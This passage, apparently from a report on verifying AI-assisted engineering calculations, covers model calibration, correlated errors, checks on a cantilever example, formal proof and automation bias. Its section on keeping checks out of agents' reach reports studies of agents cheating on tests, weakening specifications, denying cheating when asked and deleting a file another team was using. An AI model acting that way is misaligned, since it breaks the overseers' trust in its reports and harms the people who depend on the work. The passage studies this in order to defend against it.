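Reasoning models, a newer kind, give more informative confidence figures. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and the chance of being right for five reasoning models, and 0.48 for the models without reasoning. The models without reasoning gave a multiple of 5% about nine times in ten, so many of their answers had the same stated confidence. Overconfidence grew as the tasks became harder, so stated confidence may be least dependable on the unusual calculations where an engineer most needs it.

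A model's general ability is a poor guide to its calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 questions, and the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. Newer models weren't always better. Two models beat the human tester on a score that combines calibration and discrimination.

It also matters when a model is asked for its confidence. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence in its maths answers had an AUROC of 0.50 before it solved the problems and 0.79 afterwards. A system that used the earlier ratings to decide which calculations need an expert would do no better than choosing at random.

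Agreement is often more informative than stated confidence. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found the two about equally well calibrated, but agreement scored more than twice as high on the paper's measure of how well each signal separates right answers from wrong ones. Althoubi tried combining the signals by giving more weight to votes with higher confidence. In 280 tests using several measures of confidence, this never produced a statistically reliable improvement over a plain majority vote.

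A team can measure the signal more directly for a particular job. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) measures the share of errors that a confidence threshold sends for review and the share that it misses. Those figures are closer to what an engineering manager needs than an AUROC is.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Checking a model's answers against a second model can reveal an error that the first always repeats, but only if the two fail on different questions, and they often fail on the same ones.

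*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of several hundred models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. More accurate models had more of their wrong answers in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

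High accuracy makes two models agree often in any case, so a fair measure of similarity has to subtract the agreement expected by chance. The standard formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy would agree on 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the models' probabilities. They found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

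Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found the same problem among much stronger models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, they had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If the errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 98.2% of the time. Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones made the errors less correlated and raised the panel's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below that of the three-model vote.

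*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates how many independent votes a panel of judges is equivalent to by dividing the number of judges by the design effect, the correction for repeated runs. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong at once on 5.1% of the items, and their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. The reference answers were majority opinions from 100 people, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

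Voting can't select a correct answer when every model is wrong, so its accuracy is limited by how often all the models fail on the same question. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all missed the same 5.2% of a set of maths problems and the same 7.9% of a set of coding tasks. No method that picks one of their answers could be right on more than 94.8% of those maths problems. The 5.2% rests on only 17 problems, but it is close to the 5% in the voting example. Chen also proves that the rate of joint failure can't be determined from the average correlation between pairs of models, so a team would have to count joint failures on its own questions.

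Averaging doesn't remove a shared error from numerical estimates. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), combining estimates from 15 small models did not reduce their shared bias. Independent biases would have shrunk by a factor of √15, or about 3.9. Wrong reference answers could make models appear to share errors, but removing the suspicious ones changed the average error by only about 5%.

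Tan and colleagues, however, found that when a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model repeated an error every time, a larger Llama model consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. The models were older and answered in free text, and the test counted only errors that both models repeated in every sample, which makes an overlap less likely. This suggests that a second model can catch many repeated errors, but the rate should be measured rather than assumed. Pan and colleagues similarly warn that engineers can't simply multiply the individual reliabilities of agents built on one model.

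### The precedent in software engineering

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the system compares the outputs or takes a majority vote. The method depends on the programs failing on different inputs.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran each version on a million random cases and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

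Six versions never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases. Independent failures at the same rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight versions failed at once.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, more than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true at limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be difficult for everyone, or that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. They didn't blame the specification for these faults.

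Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence formula predicts, not that it is useless. Their programs were short, and they cautioned that the result might not apply elsewhere. Some supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that N-version programming has returned now that models can write extra versions with little effort. One older use of it is still a good pattern, which is to respond safely whenever the versions disagree. The Airbus A310's slat and flap controls ran two different programs, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Swedish railway software turned the signals red when its programs disagreed. Neither system had to decide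 which program was right.

### What a second model catches

A second model is more useful for flagging possible errors than for voting on the answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. In about nine out of ten cases where the vote was wrong, then, at least one model had given the correct answer, and sending every split vote to an expert would have caught those errors. The expert would also have received many questions on which the majority was right.

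The same trade-off appears with two models. Suppose each gets 100 of 1,000 calculations wrong.

| Relation between the models' mistakes | Errors by the first model caught | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Both fail together in 5% of cases | 47 | 53 | 47 |

A false alarm here is a disagreement in which the first model was right. In both rows half the alarms are false, which is probably acceptable if each takes a few minutes to resolve. The share of false alarms rises as the first model improves. If it made only ten mistakes and the second model still made 100 unrelated ones, the comparison would catch nine mistakes and raise 99 false alarms.

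These figures are calculated. Measured catch rates and false-alarm rates are hard to find for models that review engineering work, and the closest evidence comes from software.

The evidence favours a separate reviewer over self-review. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct mistakes in their own output, with a "blind spot" averaging 64.5%. A cue to reconsider reduced this blind spot by 89%, so the models had much of the ability to correct themselves but weren't using it. In the finite element tests by Hamdi and colleagues, a coder and a tester that were models from different companies did very well together, although the tester approved every wrong program that got through.

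A reviewer can also trust other software too much. In *Trusting the Tool* (October 2026), Liu and Gao studied models that audit code with a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. They used 916 pairs of functions, one vulnerable and one repaired in each pair, and changed only the analyser's notes. True notes improved accuracy by about two percentage points, but false assurances that a missing safety check was present reduced the detection of real faults by up to 19 points.

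False alarms did no significant harm. When a note wrongly reported that a check was missing, the models often looked for the check and found it, but they were much less likely to dispute a note saying everything was in order. The pattern held on average across seven more models, though its size varied. An engineering reviewer that reads "solver converged" or "all stress limits satisfied" could make the same mistake.

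Liu and Gao's small pilot also suggests caution about checklists. With no notes, one model judged both versions of a function correctly in 10 of 30 pairs. With a checklist, that fell to five or six, because the model declared more functions safe. When asked to reconsider its verdicts, the model changed seven, and five of those changes wrongly flagged a repaired function as unsafe.

Telling the models to be sceptical of the notes didn't reliably help. It worked better to check each note against the code in a separate request, then show the auditor which notes were false. For one model, this recovered 12 points of accuracy on 300 new pairs that came with false assurances, and it did no harm when the notes were true. A second model gained about half as much, but that gain could have been due to chance.

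## Tests, independent calculation and formal proof

Two language models can make the same mistake because they learned from similar text. A solver, a formula or a laboratory measurement can also be wrong, but usually for other reasons, so it can catch errors that a second model would repeat. It can only catch errors in the part of the work it covers, so most of these checks can miss a misread drawing.

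### A beam with one wrong input

A cantilever is a beam with one end fixed and the other free, like a diving board. Suppose a drawing shows a steel cantilever 2 m long that carries 1,000 N at its tip. The beam lies flat, so its cross-section is 100 mm wide and 50 mm deep. Engineers calculate its behaviour with three standard formulas:

- Second moment of area, a measure of how well the shape of the section resists bending: *I* = *bd*³ / 12
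- Deflection at the tip: *PL*³ / (3*EI*)
- Peak stress, at the wall: *PLd* / (2*I*)

Here *b* is the width, *d* the depth, *P* the load, *L* the length and *E* the stiffness of the steel, 200 GPa. The tip deflects 12.8 mm and the peak stress is 48 MPa.

Suppose a language model treats the section as upright, 50 mm wide and 100 mm deep. *I* becomes four times as large, and the model calculates a tip deflection of 3.2 mm and a stress of 24 MPa. If the building standard limits tip deflection to 1/200 of the beam's length, or 10 mm, the real beam fails, although the model's figure is well within the limit.

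### Seven checks on the beam

The table lists seven checks, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | Result for the misread beam | An error it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| The code runs | Pass | A missing file |
| Units and limits are sensible | Pass | Stiffness entered a thousand times too low |
| Forces balance | Pass | A load missing from the model |
| The result settles as the mesh gets finer | Pass | A mesh that is too coarse |
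| The result matches a known solution | Depends on where the checker gets the dimensions | A wrong formula in the program |
| The result matches an independent solver | Depends on where the second model gets the dimensions | A bug in one of the solvers |
| The result matches a physical test | Fail | An effect that every calculation left out |

*A Constrained Natural-Language Interface for Variational Multi-Physics Finite Element Simulations in FEniCS* (Upadhyay and Reinhart, 2026) cites a benchmark for COMSOL, a commercial simulation program. The best method produced commands that ran 88% of the time, but it didn't fully solve any problem.

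**Units and limits.** If someone entered the stiffness as 200 MPa instead of 200 GPa, the calculated deflection would be 12.8 m, over six times the length of the beam. A rule that rejects any deflection longer than the beam would catch this. But a deflection of 3.2 mm with a stress of 24 MPa and a deflection of 12.8 mm with a stress of 48 MPa are both believable for a steel beam of this size, so the rule would accept either.

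**Force balance.** The wall must push up with 1,000 N and resist a turning moment of 1,000 N × 2 m, or 2,000 N·m. Neither figure depends on the cross-section, so the beam passes this check even though its cross-section was misread.

**Mesh refinement.** A finite element program gives an approximate answer that should converge as the elements get smaller. The invented figures below show how this might look for the two versions of the beam.

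| Elements along the beam | Flat (correct) | Upright (misread) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.000 mm | 3.000 mm |
| 20 | 12.600 mm | 3.150 mm |
| 40 | 12.750 mm | 3.188 mm |

Each time the number of elements doubles, the answer changes by a quarter as much as it did the time before. For the flat beam, the changes are 0.60 mm and 0.15 mm. If the pattern continues, all the later changes will add up to 0.05 mm, for a final answer of 12.8 mm. The answer for the misread beam converges in the same way, to 3.2 mm, so refinement shows that the program has solved its equations accurately, but not that they describe the right beam.

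Skipping this check can still be dangerous. In one of Upadhyay and Reinhart's tests, a different cantilever deflected 13.3 mm with 86 elements and 19.21 mm with about 95,000. Beam theory gives 19.20 mm, so the coarse mesh understated the deflection by almost a third. Some results never converge. In a detailed three-dimensional model, for example, the stress at the corner where the beam meets a perfectly rigid wall keeps rising as the elements shrink. Upadhyay and Reinhart avoided this problem by comparing stresses at points 20, 50 and 100 mm from the wall.

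A checker can work out the deflection by hand in about a minute, using a known formula. If the checker copies the width and depth from the model's input file, the answer is 3.2 mm and the check passes despite the error. If the checker takes them from the drawing, the same arithmetic gives 12.8 mm and the error is obvious. A ratio of exactly four between the answers is also a useful clue to the cause, because swapping the two dimensions changes the deflection by a factor of (100 / 50)².

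Running the analysis in a second solver can reveal a bug in the first. But engineers often save time by exporting the model from one program to the other, which also copies any mistakes in the model, such as swapped dimensions. To catch those mistakes, someone has to build the second model from the drawing.

A physical test measures the real beam, so its result doesn't depend on how anyone interpreted the drawing. Hanging about 102 kg from the tip applies 1,000 N and lowers the tip by 12.8 mm. A test can also reveal effects that all the calculations above left out, such as the beam's own weight of about 770 N, which lowers the tip by another 3.7 mm. But a single test of one beam provides little information about other loads, or about cracks that might form after a million cycles. Testing also comes late, when changes are expensive.

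### Three layers of checks for structural design

*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines several of these checks. A user describes a structure in ordinary language, and a language model, DeepSeek V4, proposes its dimensions and materials. OpenSeesPy, an open-source structural analysis program, calculates the forces, stresses and deflections. The system covers beams supported at both ends, cantilevers, continuous beams with several supports, trusses and frames.

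| Layer | What the system checks | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Engine | Ten standard cases, two for each kind of structure | Within 1% of theory for cantilevers and beams supported at both ends; within 2% of the reference for continuous beams and trusses; within 3% for frames |
| Model | Each new design, before the analysis | The structure has connection points, at least one fixed support and the right loads, and the user confirms a preview |
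| Result | Each new design, after the analysis | Deflection, stress and slenderness are within the limits of the building standard |

Where no simple theory was available, the reference values came from ANSYS, a commercial finite element program. The tolerance is wider for these values because the two programs divide the structure into elements differently. A 3% tolerance is tight enough to detect most bugs, but a 3% error can matter for designs close to a limit. If the program calculates a deflection of 9.8 mm and is 3% too low, the true deflection is about 10.1 mm, which is over a 10 mm limit.

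OpenSeesPy passed all ten standard cases in the comparison with ANSYS, and the system repeats them whenever someone changes the engine. ANSYS never analyses the user's own design, so the comparison shows only that OpenSeesPy works on ten known structures. Whether the results for a new structure are reliable depends on how accurately it is described.

When a design breaks a limit, the system gives the language model the calculated value, the limit, the amount by which the value exceeds it, and an instruction such as to increase the depth. The model revises the design and the program analyses it again, for up to ten rounds. If the cantilever problem were read correctly, the system would report a deflection 28% over the limit. Increasing the depth from 50 to 55 mm would reduce the deflection to 9.6 mm, and the design would pass.

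Luo and colleagues ran the system ten times on each of 44 design tasks. The share of final designs that met the standard rose from 56.8% without the repair loop to 98.6% with it. Dividing the work among several agents made no difference by itself. All three versions without the loop, including a single prompt with no tools, scored 56.8%. In a smaller test, replacing DeepSeek V4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no detectable difference either. The improvement therefore seems to come from the calculated feedback. Its size depends on the tasks, and the researchers deliberately started about half of them with sections that were too small.

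About six of the 440 runs with the loop ended in a design that violated the standard. All of these designs were frames. The system could resize a frame's members but not change their layout, and resizing alone didn't fix these designs. It marked them as failures and listed the remaining violations, which is much safer than passing them on without a warning.

The 98.6% figure counts designs that the system's own checker judged to meet the standard, so it would include the misread cantilever. The engine is accurate for cantilevers, the model has a support and a load, and 3.2 mm is well within the 10 mm limit. Only the preview, which shows the dimensions, could reveal the mistake. In the trials, a script gave the responses meant to come from a person, so the results don't show how often people would notice a swapped width and depth.

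The loop also removed excess material. The average minimum safety factor, which is how many times stronger or stiffer a design is than it needs to be, fell from about 10.4 to 6.7. That is still generous, but a smaller margin leaves less room for input errors. In the cantilever, swapping the dimensions halves the calculated stress, so a calculated safety factor of 6.7 against excessive stress would actually be about 3.4.

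### Letting the model fill in a form

Upadhyay and Reinhart limit the language model's role much more strictly. Their model turns an engineer's request into a structured specification with fields for the shape, material, supports, loads and type of analysis, but it never writes the equations or the code that solves them. A conventional program checks the specification and passes it to one of five solver templates written by people, which cover ordinary elastic bending, rubber-like materials, permanent deformation of metal, heating, and the growth of cracks.

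The templates can therefore be tested once and reused. Upadhyay and Reinhart compared them with theory and published results on ten problems. Errors were below 1% for seven of the ten, about 2% for the two crack problems and about 5% for a metal bar stretched beyond its elastic limit. Users still have to stay within the range where a template works. For nearly incompressible materials such as some rubbers, the program shows a warning but continues, and the result can be far too stiff.

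The model's mistakes now occur mainly in the form. In a test with 15 requests, the model filled in a valid form on the first attempt nine times, and it corrected the other six after the checking program returned error messages. But "valid" means only that the entries were complete and physically possible. Three of the requests were deliberately invalid, and the system turned all three into acceptable forms instead of rejecting them. In safety-critical work, that could be worse than an error message, because the engineer might get an accurate analysis of a structure nobody had requested. The system did reject a very short request for an L-shaped bracket that left out the material and most of the supports.

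The form doesn't cover every shape, so the model writes code to build the geometry of unusual parts. This worked in nine of ten cases. The tenth, a part with a rounded slot, failed the geometry check three times, so the system stopped before analysing it.

A template would also calculate 3.2 mm for the misread cantilever, since 50 mm and 100 mm are both valid entries. But a reviewer can compare a template's dozen entries with the drawing in a few minutes, whereas reading several hundred lines of new solver code takes far longer and requires more expertise. The finite element tests by Hamdi and colleagues also suggest that templates help, since supplying the difficult formulas removed the best model's plate-bending errors.

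However, people have to write and test a new template for each new kind of physics. Upadhyay and Reinhart's system, for example, can't yet analyse parts that press or slide against each other, which rules out many ordinary machines. Templates therefore suit firms that repeat the same types of calculation. For new kinds of analysis, engineers will need to have code written and then test it with the stronger checks in the table.

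### How formal proof works

A formal proof can cover every case at once, whereas numerical checks cover particular cases. It is a mathematical argument written so precisely that a program can check it. In Lean, a widely used system for such proofs, someone states a theorem and supplies the steps. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the rules of logic.

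The kernel of a proof assistant checks every step of a formal proof, however the step was found, so it will reject any faulty proof a language model produces. Users need to trust the kernel, which is small enough for specialists to examine closely, but they don't need to trust the model. The main remaining risk is that the theorem isn't the one people wanted to prove.

A formal proof establishes only the statement that was formalized. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A proof checker can confirm that the result follows from its definitions, but people have to judge whether those definitions capture the theory that physicists use. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*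 that five outside experts accepted the result in November. The proof settles half of a famous prize problem. The other half, the mass gap, is a separate statement that needs its own proof.

In November, OpenAI also proved that multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*^2.25 arithmetic operations and no fewer. Doubling *n* therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the method taught in school. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the 9/4 exponent has been formalised in Lean. The theorem is about growth at very large sizes, so it doesn't establish that the new method is faster for the matrices in an ordinary simulation, such as one used in structural analysis.

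### Verified code and wrong specifications

Programmers can use formal proof to show that code meets a specification for every permitted input, which is a much stronger result than passing a set of tests. Nobody could have proved that the vibration program, which worked only on a perfect cube, was correct for all shapes, and the failed attempt would have shown that something was wrong.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested how often language models could write both a program and a proof that it met a given specification. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Verus, a tool for the language Rust, and 27% in Lean. These figures are more than a year old and probably too low for current models. Success on an earlier set of Dafny problems had already risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

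A low success rate matters less here than in ordinary programming because the verifier rejects any program without a valid proof. A failure wastes time and computing but doesn't put a faulty program into use. An error in the specification is more dangerous because nothing rejects it.

Suppose an engineer specifies a program that must approve a cantilever exactly when *PL*³ / (3*EI*) is no more than *L* / 200. A language model writes the program and a proof, and the verifier accepts both. The program then approves the cantilever with its depth increased to 55 mm, because the formula gives 9.6 mm and the limit is 10 mm. But the beam's own weight, now about 850 N, adds 3.1 mm, which brings the deflection at the tip to 12.7 mm. If the limit applies to the total deflection, the beam should be rejected.

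If the specification for a beam calculation leaves out the beam's weight, a program can do exactly what the specification requires, and a valid proof can confirm this, without exposing the error. Running more tests against the same formula wouldn't expose it either. Someone who understands beams has to notice the omission.

A specification can also be too weak. If it required only that the program never approve a beam that exceeds the limit, a program that rejected every beam would satisfy it. Engineers can find some of these gaps by checking the specification against a few beams they already know should pass and a few they know should fail.

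### Keeping checks out of the agent's reach

All of these checks depend on the agent being unable to change them. Otherwise, it can weaken the specification to make the proof easier, or raise the deflection limit from 10 mm to 15 mm. Training can encourage this behaviour. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that unless developers design training tasks carefully, models may learn unintended solutions that still earn a high reward. Researchers call this reward hacking.

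In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published tests of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios used 11 environments, with five runs of each variant.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
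|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates are rough. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences near the top of the table mean little, but the difference between 4% and 50% is too large to be due to chance. The scenarios were designed to detect cheating, and agents may have fewer opportunities to cheat in everyday engineering. Gray Swan also counts behavior other than tampering with a scorer. In an example Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

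Choosing a model with a low cheating rate helps, but even 0.8% means about eight cheating runs in every 1,000 similar tasks. Asking the agent afterwards whether it cheated isn't a dependable safeguard. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

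Cheating can also spread when agents see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any other submissions. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheating submission that had been accepted, the rate was 94%.

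Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. Among agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on new problems with no earlier submissions in view, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Engineering teams that run many agents on one project therefore have good reason to remove rejected work from shared folders as well as label it.

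Restricting what agents can access takes little effort and seems to work well. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), simple changes to the test environment cut cheating by 87.7% without reducing the share of tasks that agents completed properly. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier and cheated in only a few per cent of runs before the changes, so the reduction could differ for current models.

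For the cantilever, the agent could submit its program to a separate computer that holds the drawing's dimensions, the deflection limit and the reference answers. The agent could read the result but not change the check or its data. The check should include cases that the agent hasn't seen, because a program that always returns 12.8 mm would pass a test on the 2 m beam but fail one on a 3 m beam, which deflects 43.2 mm.

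The repair loop built by Luo and colleagues works because the language model receives feedback on exactly which limit its design broke and by how much. But a model that revises a design until the checker accepts it may produce one that passes only because of a gap in the checker. One solution is to give detailed feedback during the design work and withhold a separate set of checks until the end, with different load cases and an independent solver. If a design fails those final checks, engineers should find out why the earlier ones missed the problem before sending it back for revision.

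### When a low success rate is acceptable

A model that is wrong most of the time can still be useful if a good test checks its outputs before anyone relies on them. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins. One aim was to design small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the laboratory results. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, while specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences and selected the candidates. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets, with at least one success for each of the five targets.

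A success rate of 10.9% means that about 89% of designs fail, which would be unacceptable for stress calculations. In protein design, most failures waste only the cost of making and testing a protein. If each design had an independent 10.9% chance of success, then by the Pass@k formula a laboratory would need to test about 26 designs for a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. Real targets differ in difficulty, so some would need many more designs.

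A better model still saves money. 凤凰网 notes that the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein design model, reported a success rate of 19%. At that rate, about 14 designs would be enough. The two rates come from different experiments, so they aren't directly comparable. GPT-6 also did much better at redesigning existing proteins than at inventing new ones. In one redesign test, 128 of 182 designs (70%) attached to their targets.

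The laboratory test has to be accurate, particularly when few designs work. Suppose 110 of 1,000 designs attach to their target, and the test detects all of them but gives a false positive for 5% of the rest. It would produce about 45 false positives, so 29% of the positive results would be wrong. If only ten designs worked, there would be about 50 false positives, and 83% of the positive results would be wrong. Retesting the designs that tested positive, preferably with a different method, would remove many of the false positives.

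The test also has to measure what matters for the next decision. A protein that attaches to its target is worth studying further, but it may not be safe or effective as a medicine. It would need animal studies and clinical trials before doctors could prescribe it.

Engineers can use the same approach when they have a similarly decisive test, which they do for a bracket but not for a hazard study. A model could propose 100 bracket shapes, a validated solver could reject 95 of them, and a workshop could build the best two and load them until they break.

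## What human reviewers catch and miss

When no test can settle whether a model's output is correct, as in a hazard study, the main safeguard is a person who reads the output and decides whether to accept it.

### Four steps in a review

To stop an error, a reviewer has to notice that something needs checking, work out the right answer, decide which answer to believe, and act on that decision. If a language model gives a stress of 50 MPa for a pressure vessel whose true stress is 100 MPa, for example, the reviewer has to question the figure, calculate 100 MPa, trust that result over the model's, and correct the error.

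| Step | What the reviewer does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Picks out the stress as a figure to check | 50 MPa looks normal for a steel vessel |
| Re-deriving | Calculates the stress from the drawing | The reviewer reuses the model's formula, or skips the calculation |
| Judging | Chooses between 50 and 100 MPa | The reviewer assumes that the model is right and the hand calculation is wrong |
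| Acting | Corrects the report or stops the work | The deadline is tomorrow, and the reviewer lets it go |

Re-deriving usually takes the most time, so it is tempting to skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. One model read a paper's code and reported a problem that, if real, would make the paper's core data wrong. The scientist assessing that review commented that a human reviewer "would not open up the raw code". Another scientist confirmed an AI reviewer's finding by asking Claude Code, an AI programming tool. That saves time, but both models could make the same mistake.

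### Wrong statements and missing ones

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to overlook what it left out, with too little checking. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) uses the standard names for the two forms of this bias. A commission error is giving up a correct judgement for a wrong automated one, and an omission error is missing a problem that the automation failed to flag.

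A reviewer can find an incorrect entry in a hazard table, such as a wrong valve pressure, by checking the row against the drawing. A missing row is harder to find because there is no entry to check, and the reviewer has no obvious point at which to stop looking.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared people who saw all of an AI model's predictions about patients with people who saw them with the uncertain ones withheld. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, in which people miss a real problem. A hazard tool that leaves out uncertain rows could also increase false negatives if reviewers take a missing row to mean that there is no hazard.

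### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

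| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The study compared this with their accuracy when the suggestion was correct, rather than when they worked unaided, so some of the gap may come from correct suggestions improving their ratings. Users would also be unlikely to trust a product for long if it was wrong 30% of the time.

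Experience gave better protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans, with and without an AI system's marks. On the scans where the AI raised false alarms, inexperienced readers rated the scan normal in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marks. The numbers are small, so the protection may be weaker than it looks.

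Software meant to help reviewers can make the most skilled ones miss more. Roy and colleagues cite a study by Povyakalo and others of software that marks possible cancers. The software raised the share of cancers found by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from healthy cases, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best readers. An average over all the readers would have hidden most of that loss.

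### Annotators and army cadets

A much larger experiment shows which errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a figure supposedly extracted by AI, and marked each figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had written these figures themselves to control the errors.

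| Error in the suggested figure | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Right number from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Figure that broke the rules for what counts as emissions | 31% |

The workers could find the first two errors by looking carefully at the table, but to find the third they had to understand the rules. A wrong formula in a stress calculation is more like the third error, although an engineer would know the subject far better than these workers knew emissions accounting.

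Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to reject a figure. Half of the workers had to supply the correct value whenever they rejected one. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy didn't suffer. That trade might be acceptable for emissions data, but it is a poor one in safety work, where a missed error usually does more harm than a false alarm. A firm could let reviewers flag a doubtful row without correcting it.

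A bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers had no clear effect, though at £0.75 it was small. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start did not change how people treated later ones, so a few early mistakes may not make a reviewer more careful.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested whether future army officers resist bad advice better than other people. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, described as coming from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

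On the easier images, where people could check the algorithm's advice against a guide, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the public in 9.0%. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Engineers could likewise ignore a checking tool when it correctly reports an error.

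Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training helped, but they couldn't establish the cause. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice compared with the public's 52%, although adjusting for this did not remove the difference. They also took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. The experiment couldn't measure omission errors, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

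### Programmers and software requirements

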